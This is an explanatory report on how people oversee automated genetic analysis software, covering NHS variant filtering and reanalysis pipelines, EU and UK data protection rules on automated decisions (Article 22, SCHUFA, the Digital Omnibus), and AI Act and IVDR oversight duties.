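# Human oversight of automated analysis of genetic and other sensitive personal data

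## How does software turn a DNA sample into a result, and where do people come in?

Human oversight of automated genetic analysis means supervising software that reads and interprets people's DNA. Hospitals use such software to search for the cause of a rare disease, screening programmes use it to test newborns, and forensic laboratories use it to match a person to a sample from a crime scene. The software does most of the analysis, but laws and professional bodies call for a competent person to supervise the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives a working definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. How much that person can achieve depends on the stage at which they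 are involved and on how much data the software has already discarded.

### What sets genetic data apart

Genetic data is personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics, and it usually comes from analysing a biological sample such as blood or saliva. European and UK law treresults it as special category data, which receives the strictest protection. In its raw form it is a long string of bases, the chemical units written as A, C, G and T. Almost everyone carries two copies of the human genome, one from each parent, which together contain about 6.4 billion bases.

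The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), the UK's data protection regulator, gives several reasons for treating genetic information with special care. One is that people can't replace their DNA the way a bank can replace a leaked card number. Another is that relatives share it. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) describes how police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California, in 2018. Investigators compared crime-scene DNA with profiles on a public genealogy website, found distant relatives and used family records to trace a suspect. The closest relatives they identified shared only a great-great-great-grandfather with him.

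DNA can also help predict diseases and other traits, but the reliability of these predictions varies widely. Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis each result from variants in a single gene, so testing can reveal a great deal about a person who has no symptoms yet. Most traits depend on many variants together with upbringing, diet and other circumstances. For these, researchers calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's tendency towards a disease or trait.

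Finally, the interpretation of a DNA sequence depends on what is known when someone signs the result, so it can change even though the sequence stays much the same. According to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a 2024 survey of Australian genetics services, a standard catalogue of genetic disorders gains about 200 entries a year. The survey cites a review of 29 studies in which reanalysing stored data, typically about two years after the first analysis, produced a diagnosis for about 10% of the people who had none. As databases of healthy people grow, some variants that once looked suspicious also turn out to be too common to cause a rare disease.

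### From sample to list of variants

A doctor in England can order genome sequencing through the National Health Service (NHS) for a child with an unexplained developmental disorder. Laboratory staff extract DNA from a sample of the child's blood and break it into short fragments, and a sequencing machine reads the fragments, often about 150 bases at a time. Software then works out where each fragment belongs by comparing it with the reference sequence, a standard human genome.

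Laboratory staff can intervene at this stage, and so can the bioinformaticians who build and run the software. They check how many DNA fragments cover each position, because the software can miss a variant where there are too few. If they overlook such a gap, the gene may look normal in the final report. A swapped tube does more damage, because every later step can run correctly on the wrong person's DNA.

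The next step is variant calling. Software lists the variants, which are the places where the child's DNA differs from the reference sequence. A whole genome yields millions, while an exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, yields far fewer. *Whole exome sequencing identifies concurrent LDLR and ABCG8 mutations*, a 2025 report on a Saudi family with inherited high cholesterol, gives the count at each stage. The machine produced over 65 million reads per person, from which software called about 100,000 variants. Quality checks left about 85,000. Removing variants common in the general population left 16,000 to 17,000, and keeping only those likely to alter a protein or the control of a gene left about 6,200.

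When calling variants, the software may list one that is really a reading error, which a laboratory specialist can catch by looking at the underlying reads in a viewer or ordering a second test. It may also miss a variant that is there, which is harder to catch because the specialist has no listed variant to check. A given pipeline will also miss some kinds of variant altogether. Genomics England's *Limitations of the Rare Disease bioinformatics pipeline* notes that the NHS software does not report missing or duplicated stretches shorter than 2,000 bases, and that it can underestimate the length of long repeated sequences.

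### The filter

Nobody can review millions of variants, or even 6,200, for every patient, so filtering reduces them to a shortlist, which saves experts a lot of time. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* (2020) reports that one laboratory's manual method left a median of 121 variants per case to review, compared with 11 for automated shortlisting.

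At Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs the NHS pipeline, software first selects variants that are expected to change a protein, are rare in reference populations, and fit the pattern of illness in the family. "Rare" means a frequency below 0.1% for diseases that one altered copy of a gene can cause, and below 1% for diseases that require two. The software then applies a virtual gene panel, a list of genes that experts accept as causes of the patient's type of disease. Variants in those genes go into Tiers 1 and 2 for review. The rest go into Tier 3, which specialists can open but do not routinely read.

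*Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) examined how this worked for 29,405 patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project, the programme that led to the present NHS service. The software sent 56,642 variants for review. The median patient had one, and 39.5% of patients had none. Another 5.3 million candidates, about 180 per patient, fell outside the gene panels.

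Specialists eventually recorded 6,506 variants as fully or partly explaining a patient's disease. Of these, 1,244 (19%) were not on the shortlist. People found them by searching outside the panel, changing the filters or running a different program. The shortlist probably missed more, since the count can include only variants that someone found. However, these patients joined between 2015 and 2018, and Genomics England has since changed the software. From March 2023, for example, it has also prioritised variants already recorded as disease-causing.

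Software can discard the variant that causes a child's disease. For example, a child may inherit the variant from a parent who carries it but never fell ill. The doctor's referral lists the parent as healthy. If the software is set to expect illness in every carrier, it finds that the variant does not follow the disease through the family and drops it. The laboratory then reports no finding, and years later the child still has no diagnosis. The referring physician and the laboratory are best placed to prevent this, because the software works from the diagnosis and family details in the referral. Genomics England leaves it to the reporting laboratory to check those details before issuing a report.

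Filters also let through variants that do not belong on the shortlist, and this happens more often for some patients than others. Patients of East African ancestry had nearly three times as many shortlisted variants as patients of European ancestry, after adjustment for other differences. In one patient with intellectual disability, the software shortlisted a variant in a gene called *CHAMP1* that was absent from the reference database. Tallman and colleagues found the variant in 2.2% of gene copies from a small East African comparison group, which is far too common for a severe disorder that begins in early childhood. A specialist with only the patient's file and the original database could not have known this. When the researchers added frequencies from better-matched populations, 24.3% of the East African group's shortlisted variants were removed, with no loss of recorded diagnoses.

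### Classification, report and decision

What survives the filter reaches a laboratory specialist, in the NHS a clinical scientist. The specialist carries out variant classification, which places each variant on a five-step scale:

- **Benign:** the evidence shows that the variant does not cause the disease.
- **Likely benign:** the evidence points that way but is weaker.
- **Variant of uncertain significance:** the evidence does not settle the question.
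- **Likely pathogenic:** the variant probably causes disease.
- **Pathogenic:** the evidence that it causes disease is strong.

The specialist checks the software's shortlist by weighing several kinds of evidence under published criteria. This evidence includes how common a variant is, whether other patients have it, and the output of other software. Duong and Solomon (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, observe that laboratories worldwide routinely use CADD, a machine-learning tool, to help assess variants, and that newer deep-learning tools are starting to replace such methods.

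Even so, human review greatly changes the result. Only 9.3% of the shortlisted variants in the 100,000 Genomes data were recorded as diagnostic, and 19.3% of patients received a full or partial diagnosis. Classifying a variant too severely can lead to treatment for the wrong disease, and relatives may be tested for a harmless variant, while classifying it too mildly leaves a patient without a diagnosis even though the specialist had the relevant variant on screen.

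The laboratory then writes the report. Genomics England's *Pipeline Overview* states that the company does not interpret the genome clinically. NHS laboratory staff must carry out the full review, confirm variants where required, and authorise the result. A common danger is that the report does not state its limits, because a family can easily take "no variant found" to mean "no genetic cause".

In the last step, a physician judges whether the variant explains the patient's illness, and a genetic counsellor, who is trained to help people decide about genetic tests, helps the patient understand and use the results. Both can make mistakes even when the report is sound, for instance by treating an uncertain variant as a diagnosis.

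*Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second search at Boston Children's Hospital through the data of patients whose first test had reported no variants. A neural network trained on variants from earlier cases gave each variant that remained after filtering a score between 0 and 1, and people looked only at those that scored 0.5 or more.

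| Who or what acted | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|
| Automated filters | 62,637 variants from 2,144 patients |
| Neural network | 310 variants |
| Bioinformatician | 57 variants |
| Genetic counsellor or variant curator | 45 variants |
| Treating clinicians | A likely cause in 33 of the 42 patients whose findings they received |

The first person in this chain saw about one in 200 of the filtered variants. In validation, the network picked out 83% of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants that the testing laboratory had reported, but only 32% of the uncertain ones. Some of the doctors who had ordered the original tests had left the hospital, so their departments had to find someone else to act on the findings.

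### Three positions for a supervisor

People oversee these systems in different ways. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission distinguished three, which *Human Agency and Oversight* sets out and Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) still use. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, for example by approving each result. A human "on the loop" helps design the system and monitors it while it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

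The expert group warned that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and genome analysis supports this. A clinical scientist may approve every variant in a report, but no one approves the millions of automatic data deletions that precede it. The EDPS likewise notes that automated recommendations in general are already the product of a series of automated steps when they reach a human.

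The Generation Study, which aims to sequence 100,000 newborns in England, has people in all three positions. A clinical scientist and a specialist clinician review every variant the software picks out before parents hear anything. In *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening*, Kaplanis, Deen and colleagues (2025) estimated from tests on existing samples that 3% to 5% of babies would need this review and under 1% would have something to report. The other babies have no variant for a specialist to review. In samples from patients with known diagnoses, the software picked out a diagnostic variant in only about 80%. Babies with missed variants would be among those whose results no specialist reviews, so only people who monitor the system or govern its use can reduce the number of missed cases.

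The gene *CYP21A2* shows how the positions differ in practice. Variants in it can cause congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder. In a trial run on 5,855 samples from people not selected for rare disease, the software flagged the gene in 12, more than 30 times as many as the disorder's frequency in the UK would predict. Specialists could not resolve the cases individually because this region of the genome is too complex to check in their usual viewer. The team removed the gene from the study.

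## When does data protection law require a human to decide?

Data protection law requires a human to take part in certain important decisions about people, and it is stricter when those decisions use genetic data. The EU's rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept a copy after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Both versions place the duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, such as a hospital or an insurer.

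Neither version requires a person to check every automated step. A hospital can let software discard millions of variants from a child's genome without supervision, as long as the software doesn't make a decision with serious consequences for the child on its own. Much of the legal argument is about when processing becomes a decision.

### The general rule in Article 22

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has held that this right is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. An organisation therefore has to check whether it may automate a decision before it does so.

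The court set out this reading in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023, and also held that "decision" has a broad meaning. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight it gave each factor, saying this was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

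The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant could then ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

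A decision is "solely" automated if no one takes a meaningful part in it, even if an employee approves every result without considering the case. Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 only if a competent person considers the case before the decision takes effect, rather than only after a complaint.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a state benefit has a legal effect because it changes what someone is entitled to. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities added decisions that affect access to health services. Software that only picks the time of a blood test would rarely qualify.

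An organisation may still automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Lawyers argue most about the word "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. As for authorisation by law, the German court that referred the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice seriously doubted whether Germany's law on credit scoring was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to check.

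When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must include the safeguards.

Article 15 of the GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing how the organisation reached it. The court explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An explanation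 of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A clinic might explain that a patient's disease-risk score would have been "average" instead of "high" without their family history. This could help the patient notice that someone had entered a relative's diagnosis incorrectly. It would help little if the software had misread a variant, since few patients could recognise such an error from any explanation.

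### Why the usual medical ground is not enough

Genetic data needs a further justification because Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of special category data unless one of ten grounds applies. Hospitals often rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical diagnosis, preventive medicine and treatment by professionals who owe a duty of secrecy. On this ground, a hospital can sequence a patient's genome and analyse it with software without the patient's consent under data protection law, though medical law may still require consent to the test.

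Under Article 22(4), solely automated decisions with significant effects may be based on special category data only if the person has given explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a), or if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). The organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place. Medical diagnosis, public health, scientific research and the vital interests of a patient who cannot consent are not among the permitted grounds.

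Suppose a hospital wants software to read a cancer patient's genome and choose a drug without a doctor's involvement. Article 9(2)(h) allows the analysis but not the automated choice. The hospital could ask for explicit consent, which would also satisfy the general rule in Article 22(2). But consent must be freely given, and a patient who would otherwise go untreated has little choice. The hospital would probably have to offer to let a doctor decide instead.

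The hospital could instead look for a law that allows the automated decision in the public interest. Article 9(2)(g) requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and contains specific safeguards, so the hospital can't declare for itself that its system serves the public. In most hospitals, the easiest solution is for a doctor to make the decision. Article 22 then no longer applies, and the hospital can rely on the ordinary medical ground.

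According to a recital, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern children. Recitals are not binding on their own, and under the 2018 guidelines this one is not an absolute ban. But many patients who have their genomes sequenced for a rare disease are children. A hospital that relied on a parent's consent would still have to justify why it needed to automate the decision.

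### The UK rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles on automated decision-making, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. For ordinary personal data, they reverse the default, so an organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. The main exception is that it cannot base such decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies.

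The prohibition still applies to special category data, with two exceptions under Article 22B. The first is explicit consent. On a literal reading, this consent has to cover all the personal data behind the decision, not only the sensitive part, so a company would not meet the condition if a customer had consented to the use of their DNA but not to the use of spending records that the company bought elsewhere and combined with it. The second exception requires both that the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and that substantial public interest applies.

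These conditions apply even if the decision rests only "partly" on special category data. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), says that even a small amount counts. It gives the example of a financial firm that searches for fraud across bank records, credit card sales and social media. The firm does not generally use special category data, but it processes so much information that it sometimes picks up details of people's health or trade union membership, so it has to meet the stricter conditions.

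| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Unlawful unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed | Lawful with safeguards, except on the basis of recognised legitimate interests |
| Genetic and other special category data | Also needs explicit consent or substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
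| Medical diagnosis as the only ground | Not enough | Not enough |
| Right to human intervention | Where the decision rests on a contract or consent; otherwise depends on the authorising law | For every significant, solely automated decision |

EU and UK rules are closer for genetic data than for anything else, but they may differ on what it means for the law to "authorise" a decision. In the EU, the authorising law must itself contain suitable safeguards. In the UK, the ICO considers that a general power under statute or common law can be enough, even if no legislation expressly mentions automation, provided that automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use the power. This could help an NHS body that has a general duty to provide care, but it would still have to meet one of the 23 substantial public interest conditions in UK law and document why automation was reasonable.

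The UK text gives individuals more protection in one respect. Whichever ground the organisation relies on, Article 22C requires it to inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to challenge the decision. However, the government can change much of the detail. Under Article 22D, a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

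### When an inference becomes sensitive data

A DNA sequence from a blood sample is clearly genetic data. Information that software could use to infer something sensitive, such as a shopping history that suggests diabetes, is harder to classify. If it counts as special category data, the stricter rules apply to decisions that use it.

The EU court has interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to publish their partners' names (C-184/20), it held that the names counted as sensitive data because readers could infer an official's sexual orientation from them. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21) in 2023, the court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary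 data together without separating them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

In Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, the court found that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data. The court considered it enough that customers were probably buying the medicines for themselves, even though the pharmacy could not be sure.

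Under the ICO's draft guidance, inferred information counts as special category data if the organisation intends to infer something about, say, someone's health, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. This applies however confident the organisation is that the inference is right. Data protection law also still applies when an organisation describes its prediction as a fact about a group, if it then links the group to a particular person. UK courts may consider EU rulings made after 2020, such as these three, but they don't have to follow them.

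A life insurer's software might learn from past claims to charge more to people who buy certain foods, even though nobody at the insurer set out to identify people with diabetes. An EU court could well treat the purchases as health data, because the customer's health can be inferred from them and the insurer's purpose is irrelevant. In the UK, the insurer could argue that it never intended to infer an illness, but that argument would be much weaker once its staff understood why the pattern predicted claims.

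The EU court has not said how weak a clue can be and still make data sensitive. A surname or postcode can hint at someone's ethnic origin, so if every hint counts, very little personal data remains ordinary. The UK test is easier to apply, but it gives an organisation a reason not to look closely at what its model has learned.

For genetic risk, the difference between the two tests is often smaller than it seems. If a woman carries a variant in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, her brother usually has a 50% chance of carrying it too. Lawyers may disagree about whether her result is also his genetic data, but the GDPR's recitals include disease risk in health data. A clinic that deliberately used her result to estimate his risk would therefore be processing special category data about him under either test.

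### Three cases

#### An insurer that sets prices from a genetic risk score

Someone applies online for life insurance, and software sets the premium using a polygenic score for heart disease. No employee sees the application. If the software refuses cover, the effect is almost certainly significant. Whether a higher price has a significant effect is more debatable. The 2018 guidelines suggest that price differences can be significant when they are large enough to effectively exclude someone. A surcharge of a few euros a month would probably not be significant.

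If the effect is significant, an EU insurer cannot rely on its contract with the customer alone to justify the decision, because the score is special category data. It could ask for explicit consent, but a customer who can't get a policy without agreeing may not be consenting freely. Insurers would argue that the customer can buy from a competitor, but that argument is weaker if all the large insurers ask for the same score.

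A UK insurer could also use the insurance condition, one of the 23 public interest conditions, which expressly includes genetic data. It would still have to show that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. On the ICO's reading of the contract condition, it would also need to show that no reasonable, less intrusive method was available. That is difficult because insurers have long priced life cover without polygenic scores.

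Under the SCHUFA ruling, an EU testing company that calculates scores for insurers may itself be making the automated decision if its scores largely determine their prices. It would then need its own justification.

Adding a human underwriter would satisfy Article 22 but might not make the practice lawful. The GDPR lets member states set extra conditions for genetic data, and several restrict its use in insurance. In the UK, a code agreed between the government and the Association of British Insurers allows insurers to ask for a predictive genetic test result only for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance policies above £500,000.

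#### A laboratory report sent to a physician

Under the NHS arrangements, laboratory staff review the variants and authorise the report, and a physician then decides what to do. People are involved at both points, so the decision is not solely automated and the hospital can rely on the ordinary medical ground.

The law is less clear if a laboratory releases the software's classification without review. A lawyer for the patient would cite SCHUFA and argue that few physicians can check a variant's classification themselves, so if they nearly always act on it, the classification is in effect the decision. A lawyer for the laboratory would answer that SCHUFA was about contracts and that a physician has a professional duty to weigh the result against symptoms, family history and other tests.

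The laboratory's argument is stronger when the physician actually combines the result with other evidence, such as a confirmatory test, and weaker when one result leads automatically to one treatment. If the patient's argument succeeded, the laboratory would need explicit consent or a suitable law.

The rules are harder to apply to negative results. In the search at Boston Children's Hospital, people examined only 310 of the variants that remained after filtering, so at least 1,800 of the 2,144 patients had no variant examined by a person in that round. If a European hospital did the same, one of those patients might complain that software alone had decided to end the search. The hospital could reply that it had made no new decision and that the patient was no worse off than before. That reply seems right for a second search, which follows an earlier test with human review, but it is less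 convincing for screening, where the automated result may be the only one a family ever receives.

#### An automated health report sold to a consumer

A customer posts a saliva sample to a company and receives an online report that no one at the company has read. It puts their risk of breast cancer at twice the average. The company would probably say that it has provided information and decided nothing. SCHUFA supports this to some extent, because the score in that case counted as a decision because of what a third party did with it, whereas here only the customer acts on the score.

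A report can still affect someone's health considerably. A customer with a high score may seek surgery, and one with a low score may skip a screening appointment. Some lawyers would regard that as a significant effect, while others would attribute it to the customer's own choice. The company's position seems stronger if it only reports a risk, and weaker if the same software also decides something about the customer, such as whether they qualify for a follow-up scan the company provides.

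The company needs a ground under Article 9 whether or not the report counts as an automated decision, and the obvious one is explicit consent. If the report does count, a general agreement to DNA testing is unlikely to be enough, because the ICO expects an organisation to give specific information about the automated decision, including the logic involved and the likely consequences. The company would also have to provide human intervention on request, so it would need access to someone competent to reconsider a genetic result, not just a customer service agent who can resend the report.

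### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data and technology. The article currently begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposed version would instead begin by allowing significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but only in the same three situations as before. It would also add that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

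The Commission presents this as a clarification that gives organisations more legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In practice the change may matter less than the critics suggest, since the word "only" would still rule out automation in any other situation.

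The change to the rule on contracts is more substantial. Under the strict view in the 2018 guidelines, a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and a human decision is often the obvious one. The Commission's text would make that comparison matter much less. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that automation could become legally justified simply because a company has built its business around it.

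The contract exception, however, has never been enough for genetic data, and the Commission did not propose to change the grounds in Article 22(4). An insurer that used a polygenic score would still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest ground. The reform would have more effect on decisions that use ordinary data, so it becomes more important whether an inference about someone's health counts as sensitive.

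The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has changed its position several times. Its first draft, in February 2026, would have dropped the Commission's changes to the rules on automated decisions, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision and kept the limits on special category data. But its recital on Article 22 still provides that a company may automate a decision that a human could take, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems.

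Governments then postponed an agreement planned for June, after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR changes in that position without mentioning automated decisions. This suggests that Article 22 was not among the main points, but the May wording may not have survived. Other provisions did change after May. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes how a clause on using personal data for AI was reduced to a recital in May and restored as a full article in September. The exact wording should be in Council document 14756/26, which noyb's *AI* (2026), a privacy group's criticism of the agreement, identifies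 as the approved text.

The European Parliament has yet to settle its own position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the Council only after it has done so, and the present Article 22 still applies until a new law takes effect.

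## What do medical device and AI rules require of the product and its user?

A hospital can satisfy data protection law by having a doctor make the decision, but this achieves little if the doctor can't tell what the software is able to detect. Product law applies earlier, placing duties on the company that makes the software and the organisation that uses it, so that whoever supervises the system has the means to do so.

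In the EU, these requirements come from the AI Act of 2024 and the law on medical devices. The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems and have not taken effect yet.

### What the maker must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as running software designed for adult cancer patients on a child's sample. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software might not release a report until a specialist has opened the underlying DNA reads, or the instructions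 might call for a second specialist to check unusual results.

Under Article 14(4), supervisors must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. With genetic software, that includes knowing which kinds of variant it can't detect and which populations its reference data represents poorly. Supervisors may also need figures from many cases, such as a running count, because a specialist who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that the software shortlists far more variants for patients of some ancestries than for others.

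Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The article mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, as most clinical genetic software does. But the duty is weak, because the provider must help people stay aware of the bias but does not have to show that they resist it. A provider could argue that a warning and training material are enough. A more ambitious provider might hide the software's classification until the specialist has recorded their own.

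Supervisors must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A newcomer might take a score of 0.5 from the neural network at Boston Children's Hospital to mean an even chance that the variant causes disease. A provider would have to explain what such a score means and, where possible, show the evidence behind it.

Supervisors must be free not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. If a specialist rejects a "benign" label, the correction must appear in the final report. The provider could also let specialists override a filter by reopening the list of discarded variants, although they would still need a reason to look.

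Finally, supervisors must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. In a genetics laboratory this would mostly mean holding back reports, such as when a faulty update makes the software miss variants in one gene. Patients would then wait longer for results, so the laboratory would need another way to analyse urgent samples.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

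### What the user must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A technician who understands the software doesn't qualify without the authority to hold back a report, nor does a head of department who has never learned how the software ranks variants. Support presumably includes enough time, but the AI Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may review. The hospital can still decide how to organise its staff.

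The user must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the user controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for genetics, because a patient whose cancer-risk variant was missed may not fall ill for 20 years, and an investigator would then need the logs to find out whether the software or the reviewer made the mistake.

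The duty in Article 26 of the Act to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. An insurer that prices policies with such a system must therefore inform its customers. Article 26 does not require a hospital that uses a regulated diagnostic product to tell its patients, though medical or data protection law may.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for their obligations. They argue that hospitals need to start training now, because clinicians can't oversee or override a system they don't understand. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, relaxed a separate, general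 duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### When is genetic software a high-risk AI system?

The AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Boston neural network clearly qualifies. A filter that drops every variant above a fixed frequency probably doesn't, even though it discards far more data than the network, unless it is part of a larger system that does qualify.

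Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI software is high-risk as a regulated product if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess the product.

One of those laws is the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which governs tests on samples taken from the body. It also covers software that uses those samples to provide information about a disease or a predisposition to one. The IVDR puts human genetic testing in class C, the second highest of its four risk classes. Before selling a class C device, a maker must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. AI software sold to hospitals for classifying patients' variants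 would therefore normally be high-risk. The July 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component", but this makes little difference for software that is itself the diagnostic product.

Software can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This would include an insurer's AI system that sets premiums from a polygenic score, even if the software were not a medical device.

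The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, for example by estimating someone's health to set their insurance premium. It also covers only the listed uses, so the maker of a diagnostic product cannot claim it by calling the product's variant filter "preparatory".

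Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either, according to the legal news site Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines. But a doctor's meaningful involvement can take a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR.

#### Software that a hospital builds for itself

Many genetics laboratories write some of their own software. Article 5(5) of the IVDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system and publish a declaration about the device. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. From 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

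If the IVDR doesn't require an outside assessment, the second condition for a high-risk product isn't met. On a literal reading, a hospital's own variant classifier is therefore not high-risk, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to it. This reading seems stronger than the alternative, although the guidelines are still in draft and no court has settled the point. The draft guidelines give some support to the objection that the danger to patients is the same whoever wrote the software, since they don't let a manufacturer avoid the high-risk class by choosing an easier assessment procedure. But a hospital that uses the in-house exemption isn't choosing between procedures, because the law requires no outside assessment of its device.

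The exemption would not help if the hospital's software had a listed use, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital would then have the duties of both provider and deployer because, under the Act, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if it is the only user.

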